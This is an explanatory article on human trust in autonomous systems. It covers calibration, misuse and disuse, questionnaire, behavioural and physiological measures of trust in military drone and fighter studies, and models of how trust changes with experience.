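# Human Trust in Autonomous Systems: Experience, Simulation and What the Operator Needs to Know

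## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system?

Human trust in autonomous systems is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. The operator is the person who supervises it and can accept, check, override or stop what it does. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Researchers have since studied this idea in simulated industrial plants and driving simulators, and in the field with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and working factories. Operators let a machine's errors through when they trust it too much and fail to make full use of it when they trust it too little.

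A fighter pilot who directs several drones has a demanding version of the job. The US military is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed and partly autonomous jets directed by a pilot in a crewed fighter. In a Navy simulator, F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several CCAs, according to *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, a statement from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. In the air, an F-22 pilot directed only one CCA, a YFQ-44A, in October 2026, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the drone's own software interpreted them and flew the manoeuvres, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The Air Force has not disclosed what those manoeuvres were, according to Airforce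 Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. By November several CCAs had flown in formation for the first time, using software from the company Shield AI, according to Stassis's later report, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

Suppose one of the pilot's drones is watching the sector to the north and reports nothing. The pilot can let it carry on, which takes no attention but leaves the pilot exposed if the drone has missed something. The pilot can check by looking at the raw sensor picture or sending a second drone. Or the pilot can take over by giving the drone new orders or searching the sector in person, which leaves the other drones unsupervised for a while.

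A pilot cannot check everything the drones do. If each of four drones needs a ten-second check every minute, the checks take two-thirds of the pilot's time, leaving one-third for flying their own aircraft. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that an executive at General Atomics, which builds one of the CCAs, has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, and the aircraft then carries out the firing sequence within limits that the pilot has set. But a pilot who bases that decision on a drone's report is still trusting the drone.

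### An attitude, and what it is not

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, is a review that defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person.

Both conditions do some work. Uncertainty is there because an operator who could foresee everything the machine would do could plan around it, and would have no need of trust. Trust matters when the machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, or when nobody can watch it directly. Lee and See add that it matters less in stable workplaces that run on fixed procedures, since the procedures already remove much of the uncertainty. Vulnerability is there because the operator must have something to lose. A pilot who watches someone else's drone on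 a screen may have a view about how good it is, but nothing of the pilot's own depends on it. (This is a reason for some care with laboratory experiments in which a wrong choice costs the participant a few points.)

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances permit. The behaviour at the end of this chain is reliance, which means leaving the machine to act or taking no precaution while it signals that all is well. Other writers treat trust itself as behaviour. The most widely used definition of trust between people, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention.

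They argue that trust should be kept separate from reliance because an operator's trust does not by itself determine whether they use a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. Workload, self-confidence and risk also affect what the operator does. A pilot whose opinion of a drone stays the same may leave it alone in an exercise but check it in combat, where the risk is higher. A researcher who defined trust as reliance would have to report a change in trust in each of these cases, even though the operator's view of the machine had not changed.

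People also confuse trust with two properties of the machine, reliability and trustworthiness. Reliability is how often the machine does its task correctly under stated conditions. Trustworthiness is what the machine can do for the operator in the task at hand, and Lee and See treat it as another word for capability. Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness can all differ in a single case. Suppose that the drone watching the northern sector has a reliability of 98%, measured by how many approaching aircraft it detected in trials over the desert in clear weather. Tonight it is flying over a rough sea, where its radar picks up waves as well as aircraft. It will miss a third of the aircraft that approach, so its trustworthiness for this job is poor. The pilot doesn't know about the problem with waves but has heard squadron talk of a missed contact last month, and so has only moderate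 trust in the drone. Then a warning sounds in the pilot's own cockpit. For two minutes the pilot relies on the drone completely, giving the northern sector no thought and taking no precaution there, because the drone has signalled nothing.

Someone who had read only the trial report would wrongly call this drone trustworthy, and someone who had seen only the pilot's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the pilot trusted it completely. The attitude itself is harder to measure, and the next section covers how researchers do it.

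### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the evidence an operator uses to form this attitude under three headings, which Lee and Neville Moray had proposed in 1992.

Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how often the drone has found aircraft and how predictably it behaves. Process is how the machine works. A pilot who knows that the drone searches by radar, and that radar works poorly over rough water, can predict a failure that has never happened before. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether the operator is using it for that. If they built the drone to find fast jets at high altitude, its record is of little use to a pilot who sends it after slow, low-flying targets.

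Operators reason from one kind of evidence to another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound method, and they infer the likely method from a known purpose. Trust based on several kinds of evidence tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. Similarly, research on relationships between people finds that trust based on understanding someone's motives survives a lapse better than trust based on their record alone. Lee and See use this to explain why trust in automation appears stable in some studies and fragile in others. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from studies of trust between people.

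Operators can get process information from their senses as well as from a manual. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the arrival of computers in industrial plants in the 1980s, quoted an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire. Computer control moved him away from the boiler, and he was uncomfortable without those cues to how it was running, even though nobody had shown him that the new system performed badly.

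Purpose is the hardest heading to apply to machines. Between people it covers loyalty and goodwill, which machines lack. Lee and See answer that automation carries its designers' intentions, so an operator who relies on its purpose is relying on the designers. That seems right, and it means somebody has to tell the operator what the designers intended. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that a written description alone can produce strong trust of this kind before the operator has seen much of the machine's work.

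Trust between people also differs because people know that others are judging them, and they adjust their behaviour. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested this in 2000 with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed a second human operator was taking over, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared. This concern had no effect on delegation to the automatic controller, which was more closely related to trust. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel that they keep all of it when the partner is a machine. If so, trust predicts how operators work with machines better than it predicts how they work with each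 other.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

An operator needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do in the task and conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

Trust can match capability on average and still be wrong in particular conditions, so they add two refinements. One is resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose, as a simplification, that trust and capability are measured on the same scale from 0 to 100. The drone finds 95% of aircraft in clear air and 65% in cloud, and spends half its time in each. If a pilot's trust stays at 80, it matches the drone's average capability but has no resolution, so it is too low in clear air and too high in cloud.

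Specificity is how narrowly the operator's trust applies, both to the machine's functions and over time. With high functional specificity, the pilot trusts the drone to hold formation but doubts its ability to tell an airliner from a bomber. With low functional specificity, the pilot judges the drone as a whole, so perfect formation flying leads to undeserved trust in its ability to identify aircraft. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by its surroundings, such as when the drone enters cloud. With low temporal specificity, trust responds only to long-term changes, such as a software update that permanently improves the drone.

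Even a pilot whose trust is perfectly calibrated must consider the stakes when deciding whether to check the drone's report. Let *p* be the chance that the report is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes uncaught, and *c* the loss from running a check that would catch it. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is 5 units. If *L* is 1,000 units, the expected loss from not checking is 20, so the pilot should check. If *L* is 100, the expected loss is 2, so the pilot should accept the report unchecked, even though the drone deserves no more trust than in the first case.

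### How reliance goes wrong

In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its names for the two main failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on a machine where it is not good enough, and disuse is refusing to rely on it where it is good enough. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

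False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of real threats and goes off by mistake in 1% of harmless cases, and that one case in 1,000 is a threat. In 100,000 cases, it will sound 99 times for a threat and 999 times for nothing. About ten alarms in eleven are false despite the low error rates, so an operator may understandably start to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also put some of the blame on designers and managers who automate tasks without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains, which they call the abuse of automation.

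Complacency is checking the machine less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. In the terms used above, a complacent pilot skips checks for which *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no alarm, such as a hostile aircraft that gets through when the drone gives no warning. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the machine, such as turning to meet an attacker that is not there.

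People who tend to trust automation may be better at catching its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation, then had them monitor a machine of constant reliability. Those who scored high caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, though they say this needs investigation. At the least, the result is a reason not to infer carelessness from a personality scale.

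Adjusting trust to conditions also requires knowing what the conditions are. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot sees that the northern drone's fuel is at 30% (the first level), works out that it needs nearly all of that to get home (the second), and foresees that within a few minutes it will have to turn back and leave the north unwatched (the third). A pilot who stops at the first level will keep relying on a drone that is about to leave, despite having read the gauge correctly. Researchers disagree about how to measure situation awareness and even about where it resides, as a later section discusses.

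## How can one tell whether trust matches reliability?

To find out whether a pilot's trust in a drone is calibrated, a researcher has to measure both the trust and how well the drone does its job, then compare the two. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, draws this comparison as a graph with the machine's reliability along the bottom and the operator's trust up the side. Overtrust lies above the line where the two match, and distrust lies below it.

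A real operator is hard to place on this graph because trust and reliability are seldom measured in the same units. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that tried to calibrate people's trust and compared it with what the machine could do. All the experiments took place online or in laboratories. The reviewers concluded that the way researchers measured calibration often limited how their results could be interpreted.

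One test is whether people trust a reliable machine more than an unreliable one. This measures resolution (whether trust changes when capability does), but not whether trust is at the right level. If an operator rates a 90% reliable machine at 6 out of 7 and a 70% reliable one at 5, we can't tell from the ratings whether the operator trusts either machine too much.

### Asking operators about their trust

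Jian and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire in 2000, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. It has 12 items, some about trust and some about distrust, and operators rate each on a seven-point scale. Researchers can combine the ratings into one score or score trust and distrust separately.

A questionnaire can distinguish a pilot who leaves a drone alone because they trust it from one who is too busy to look at it. But operators usually fill it in after the task, so a single score summarizes their trust over the whole task.

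Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, asked participants about their trust more often. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator to direct four drones, known as collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), against enemy air defences. A tablet displayed how confident the drones' combined sensors were that each radar contact was a real target and not a decoy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the same tablet, and the rating panel blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. Ratings averaged 3.82 in missions where the advice was good throughout or started out good, and 2.37 in missions where it was bad throughout or started out bad.

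So stated trust can follow accuracy, at least when people learn how accurate the machine is. After each decision, participants received a report on whether the contact had been real, and the averages gave extra weight to ratings made soon after such a report. A pilot in combat may never get that feedback. (The paper's design table and its text also disagree about which advice was wrong in two of the four missions. The results make sense only if the text is right.)

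Trust ratings and reliability are measured on different scales, so nobody knows what reliability a trust rating of 3.82 out of 5 would match. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking operators how many of the machine's next 100 reports will be correct and comparing the answer with its record. This estimate reflects the operator's view of the machine's performance, but not their views of how the machine works and why it was built, which Lee and See also counted as grounds for trust.

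### Watching what operators do

A computer can log an operator's behaviour without interrupting them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behaviours that an earlier review recommended for medical research in aviation. Delegation is giving the machine a job the operator could do by hand. Compliance is following its recommendations, reliance is leaving it to run, and intervention is overriding it. Response time is how long the operator takes to act after a prompt or alert.

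But Lee and See warned that operators do all these things for reasons other than trust. Wickens adds enjoyment of the task and an employer's orders to those reasons, and reports that trust and use of the machine tend to be correlated, but often only weakly. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, the correlation between compliance and a trust questionnaire completed after each mission was 0.48, so one accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. The ratings that participants gave during the mission did not correlate significantly with compliance. Even the 0.48 may overstate the link, because Scielzo and Lin calculated it across missions with good and bad advice, and good advice raised both trust and compliance.

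The researcher also learns little from behaviour without knowing whether the machine was right. A pilot who overrides a drone has caught an error if the drone was wrong, but the override is disuse if the drone was right. The researcher can decide in advance when the machine will fail in an experiment, but after a real flight someone has to work out what the drone should have done.

### Gaze and heart rate in a jet

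A pilot in a dogfight (air combat at close range) cannot stop to answer questions, so the Air Combat Evolution programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) looked for signs of trust that instruments could record in flight. The programme developed AI to fly the dogfight while the human pilot managed the wider battle. It first measured trust aboard the L-29, a two-seat training jet, at the University of Iowa, and later put its AI in control of a modified F-16.

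Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes an arrangement in which an AI generated flight commands and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out by hand. The pilot being studied sat in the back with a battle management task to do, and it looked to that pilot as though the AI was flying. The researchers recorded how long the pilot went before disengaging the AI. They also began tracking the pilot's head and eye direction to compare the time spent looking out of the window to check on the AI with the time spent on the task. Javorsek (2022), *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing by the programme's former manager, explains the reasoning, which is to give the pilot two jobs and measure how the pilot divides attention between them.

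This set-up has an advantage over a desktop experiment because a pilot in a real jet has something to lose. The safety pilot reduces that advantage, since anyone who knows a trained human is holding the controls has less to fear from the AI.

Sensors in the cockpit also recorded the pilot's bodily responses, which gave researchers "clues" about trust, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Heart rate is only a clue because it rises with stress, and a dogfight is stressful whatever the pilot thinks of the AI. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify what drives a pilot's workload while an AI flies. The candidates included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the cockpit displays, and a heart-rate monitor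 cannot distinguish the effects of these from those of distrust.

Scielzo and Lin also measured heart rate with a wristband, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and they lost much of the data. The pilots' heart rate readings differed slightly within 30 seconds of a report on whether a decision had been right. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.02 on a logarithmic scale where individual readings typically varied by about 0.27. It also shows only that pilots react to news about their decisions, since Scielzo and Lin did not compare moments of high and low trust.

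Gaze is more informative because looking at the machine is itself a way of checking it. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots monitor an autonomous agent through live dogfights while doing a mission management task. They derived possible indicators of trust from how pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and validated these against questionnaires. But they had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. A pilot who glances at the agent every five seconds may be wasting attention or being sensibly careful, depending on how often the agent makes mistakes.

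The comparison also needed a measure of the AI's capability, which was missing and also hard to obtain. SoarTech, a company working on trust for the programme, tried giving pilots a running estimate of the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, reports that the estimate was difficult to compute and would need to be reliable to be useful.

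A researcher who measures only trust can easily mistake higher trust for better trust. DARPA's *ACE* lists both calibrating and increasing trust among the programme's aims, and these conflict whenever a pilot already trusts the AI too much. As Taylor points out, calibration sometimes means telling the user to trust the system less. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for directing pilots' attention during live manoeuvres with a simulated AI pilot. The system raised the pilots' trust, improved their performance on other tasks and lowered their workload. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

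### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used both questionnaires and behavioural measures on 17 Army aviators, so their study can test whether the two agree. The aviators had an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Before the experiment, each answered six questions about their general propensity to trust automation.

The aviators then did four trials of about five minutes each on a desktop simulation, with a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, which counted as delegation. If their performance on a task fell too low, a prompt suggested switching the automation on, and following that suggestion counted as compliance. Reliance was the total time the automation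 was on. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order. After each trial, the aviators filled in Jian and colleagues' checklist.

Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust automation also reported more trust in this particular automation, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.047, against a usual threshold of 0.05). Neither general propensity nor reported trust significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance, and the lowest reported p-value was 0.386. The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, with no significant difference.

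The work itself did make a difference. Each of the four tasks came up 68 times (17 aviators in four trials). The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of those cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they were busy, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not. Leaving the automation on was more strongly associated with delegation than with compliance.

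Task scores rose by about one point for each 10% increase in the time the automation was on. The automation did not make the aviators feel less busy, perhaps because they were monitoring it. Neither age nor flight hours predicted their scores.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to how aviators will use automation. The warning is fair, but the study is too small to show that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The aviators also had only five minutes at a time to notice any difference in reliability. The researchers varied reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how precisely it performed, and an aviator with three other tasks to do might not notice that it was slightly slow.

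The study does not show whether the aviators' trust was calibrated, either. Ranes and colleagues do not report whether checklist scores were higher at 90% reliability than at 70%. Using the automation equally at both levels may also have been the right choice. They suggest that the aviators found even 70% "good enough", and it may well have been for someone doing four tasks at once.

### Why trust cannot simply equal the reliability figure

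Whether 70% is good enough depends partly on how well the operator would do without the machine. Taylor, following a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada, defines overtrust as the operator's belief that the machine is better than they are at a task when it is actually worse. Undertrust is the reverse.

Suppose a pilot searching alone would find 80% of the aircraft in a sector. If the drone finds 70% and the pilot believes it finds 90%, the pilot will hand over the search, and the drone will find fewer aircraft than the pilot would have. If the drone finds 85% and the pilot believes it finds 99%, the pilot's estimate is still much too high, but handing over the search is the right decision. Only the first pilot overtrusts the drone by Taylor's definition, but both do by Lee and See's.

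The operator must also decide whether to check the machine's work. The earlier rule for this, that the chance of an error times the loss *L* must exceed the cost *c* of checking, holds only if a check always catches the error. Real checks miss some. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches an error, and let *p* now stand for the machine's reliability, so that the chance of an error is 1 − *p*. A check is then worthwhile when

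(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check costs 10 units and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error costs 1,000 units. If a machine is 98% reliable, checking a report saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 units, which is more than the check costs. At 99.5% reliability, it saves only 4.5 units, which is less than the check costs. The check breaks even at about 98.9%. An operator who checks every report from the 98% machine and none from the 99.5% machine is therefore acting sensibly, even though the machines' reliabilities differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

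Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the check catches. If it catches only 40%, checking the 98% reliable machine saves 8 units and is no longer worthwhile. The operator is then right to stop checking, but the machine is no safer, so someone needs to find a better check.

It is even harder to tell whether trust matches reliability when an alarm warns of a rare danger, because most such alarms are false even when the error rates are low. A single reliability figure can hide a large difference between how trustworthy the alarm is when it sounds and when it is silent. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a fault, and that the alarm sounds for 95% of faults and 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

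| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The alarm is correct in 95% of all cases, but when it sounds, it is right only 95 times in 5,090, or about 1.9% of the time. When it is silent, it is right more than 99.99% of the time. An operator who gave it 95% trust in both situations would trust it far too much when it sounded and slightly too little when it was silent.

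The operator should still investigate every time the alarm sounds, even though it is nearly always false. With the same costs as before and a check that catches 90% of faults, investigating an alarm saves 0.0187 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 16.8 units on average and costs 10. A researcher who saw the operator respond to every alarm might conclude that the operator trusted it, when the operator expected each alarm to be false and responded because of what a missed fault would cost.

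### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Some researchers think the field should aim at something other than calibration. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) complain that experimenters often measure it by how often people agree with an AI and follow its advice.

Comparing an operator's rate of agreement with the machine's reliability is inadequate because it ignores which recommendations the operator accepts. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. One operator accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 at random, which on average means 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the machine 80% of the time, which matches its reliability. But the first operator makes the right decision every time, and the second does so only 68 times on average (64 right recommendations accepted and 4 wrong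 ones rejected).

Researchers can count separately how often people follow the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. That would not answer Benk and Sokol's deeper objection, which is that calibration suits only well-defined problems, where the options and goals are fixed and somebody can say what the correct answer was. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the storm, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, and the hiker was right to trust it on that. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and measuring trust in the recommendation would not reveal that mistake. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people work out their goals and how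 to decide, as well as which option to pick.

In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) object on different grounds. Their argument carries some weight because Lee co-wrote the 2004 review that made calibration central to the field. They say that calibration research looks at how the machine influences the person but neglects how the person can influence the machine. They think designers should support trusting as a process, by building automation that responds to the people who work with it and helps resolve conflicts between goals. For example, a responsive drone might detect that the pilot keeps opening its radar picture and start sending the picture automatically. If the pilot wanted the drone to stay hidden but its software planned a closer look at a contact, they could resolve the conflict before the drone moved.

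These are good reasons to want more than calibration, but calibration is still necessary. Much of what operators supervise is well defined. An aircraft either is or isn't in the northern sector, and a pilot who overestimates the drone's ability to find one may die as a result. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems like this, but object to using it as a general-purpose approach. They also describe reliance on an AI as a form of delegation, and anyone deciding whether to delegate needs some idea of how well the delegate will do the job.

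Trust based on responsiveness has to meet the same standard. A pilot may come to trust a drone because it adapts smoothly to the pilot's habits and is pleasant to work with, even if it misses a third of the aircraft. To find out whether the trust is deserved, someone still has to compare what the pilot expects of the drone with what it can do.

Benk and Sokol also argue that a better formal definition of calibration, such as the one Guo and colleagues built from statistical decision theory in 2024, is not enough by itself, because the mathematics works only once somebody has settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth. The checking rule has the same limit, since a pilot cannot use it without at least a rough value for *L*. But a commander can often settle such things before a flight by deciding which errors would be disastrous and which reports the pilot must always verify.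 In the air, the pilot then has to judge only how likely this drone is to be wrong in tonight's conditions.

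## How does trust change with experience?

A pilot starts to form a view of a drone before flying with it. Kalluri (2026) reports in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* that Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the context, so a pilot might trust the same drone more on a quiet patrol than over enemy territory. Learned trust comes from experience.

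A person's disposition appears to matter less to trust than the machine's performance. Kalluri quotes a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of research on trust in robots, in which trust had a correlation of 0.60 with the robot's performance and only 0.22 with personal characteristics such as the propensity to trust.

Reputation and instructions also affect trust before first use. As noted earlier, a written description can produce strong trust, and what a pilot hears from the rest of the squadron also has an effect. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, built a model of trust for teams of several people and several robots, in which each person has both direct and indirect experience of a robot. In a test with 15 pairs of participants, the model predicted trust significantly better than a baseline model.

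### Sixty trials in a milk plant

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked how trust changed as participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave its two pumps and heater on automatic or control them by hand. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

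Trust crept up while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, adds that the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. To describe this, Lee and Moray used a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from the ones before it. In simplified form, it is

*T*(*t*) = *φT*(*t* − 1) + *aP*(*t*) − *bF*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

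*T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*, and *P*(*t*) is how well the plant performed on that trial. *F*(*t*) is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't, and *e*(*t*) is the model's error. The numbers *a* and *b* set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The number *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over.

Carry-over explains why the effect of a fault lingers. Suppose *φ* is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. If the plant then works normally, trust will be 1.8 points below its usual level on the next trial, 1.1 points on the one after that, and 0.6 on the one after that. (I.e. each gap is 60% of the one before.)

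Lee and Moray also proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the machine against their confidence in their own skill. This is one reason trust alone predicts behaviour poorly. For example, if a fault lowers two operators' trust from 8 to 6, the one whose self-confidence is 5 will leave the pump on automatic, and the one whose self-confidence is 7 will take over.

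*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a similar task. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it. They used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

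These habits can prevent trust from correcting itself. A pilot who refuses to use a drone will not see it do well, and a pilot who never checks it will not see many of its mistakes. (A later section deals with the complacency that can follow a long run of success.)

Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in three stages: the operator would first find its behaviour predictable, then count on it to do its job (dependability), and finally have faith that it would cope with new situations. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* reports that the results suggested the opposite order. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 male students and a reprogrammed plant, and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. With so few participants, it would be rash to conclude that any of these orders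 is right.

### How much does one mistake cost?

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show how trust responds to a machine that errs often. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with a computer aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Then, in each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. The aid recommended one of the two, participants made a final choice, and the computer told them whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale converted to 0–100.

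This design separates three things that are usually mixed up: whether the person was right on their own, whether the machine was right, and how the task turned out. The table shows the average change in trust for the six combinations that occurred often enough to analyse.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
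| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust in the aid roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. For example, when the participant was right both at first and at the end, good advice raised trust by 1.2 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7.

Trust also depended on factors unrelated to how often the aid was right. Participants who had chosen correctly and then received bad advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. A pilot who checks a drone's false report of an attacker and ignores it may likewise lose less trust in the drone than one who turns to meet the attacker, even though the drone is equally likely to repeat the mistake in both cases.

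Similarly, trust rose more when good advice corrected a participant's mistake (+1.9) than when it confirmed a correct choice (+1.2). Yang and colleagues also treat this as a bias, but it seems fairly reasonable, since a machine helps more by correcting an error than by agreeing with what the person already knew.

The size of these steps did not differ significantly between the 70%, 80% and 90% aids. Trust ended lower in the less reliable aids because they made more mistakes and the losses added up. By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the 70% aid, 73.8 in the 80% aid and 81.6 in the 90% aid. People's general propensity to trust also mattered, though less than reliability. Scoring ten points higher on the propensity scale was associated with 4.5 more points of trust at the end, compared with 13 for ten more percentage points of reliability.

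### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals. One, *α*, is the weight of the operator's good experience, and the other, *β*, is the weight of the bad. Trust is the good share of the whole:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds an amount *w*ₛ to *α*, and each failure adds an amount *w*f to *β*. The starting totals represent what the operator brings to the first meeting. (This is called the Beta model because *α*/(*α* + *β*) is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability between 0 and 1.)

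Suppose a pilot starts with *α* = *β* = 2, so trust is 0.5. For illustration only, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3.

- After ten successes, *α* is 12 and trust is 12/14, or 0.86.
- One failure raises *β* to 5, and trust falls to 12/17, or 0.71.
- After 18 more successes, *α* is 30 and trust is 30/35, which is 0.86 again.

It takes 18 successes because trust recovers only when the ratio of *α* to *β* is back to what it was. That ratio was 12 to 2, or 6. The failure added 3 to *β*, so *α* has to grow by 6 × 3 = 18. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure is

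(*w*f / *w*ₛ) × (*α* / *β*)

with *α* and *β* taken just before the failure. A pilot with high trust therefore needs more successes to get back to where they were than a pilot with middling trust, even if both give a failure the same weight.

Trust in this model also becomes steadier with experience. The pilot's first success raised trust by 0.10 and the tenth by only 0.01. A second failure, after the 18 successes, would lower trust by 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the first.

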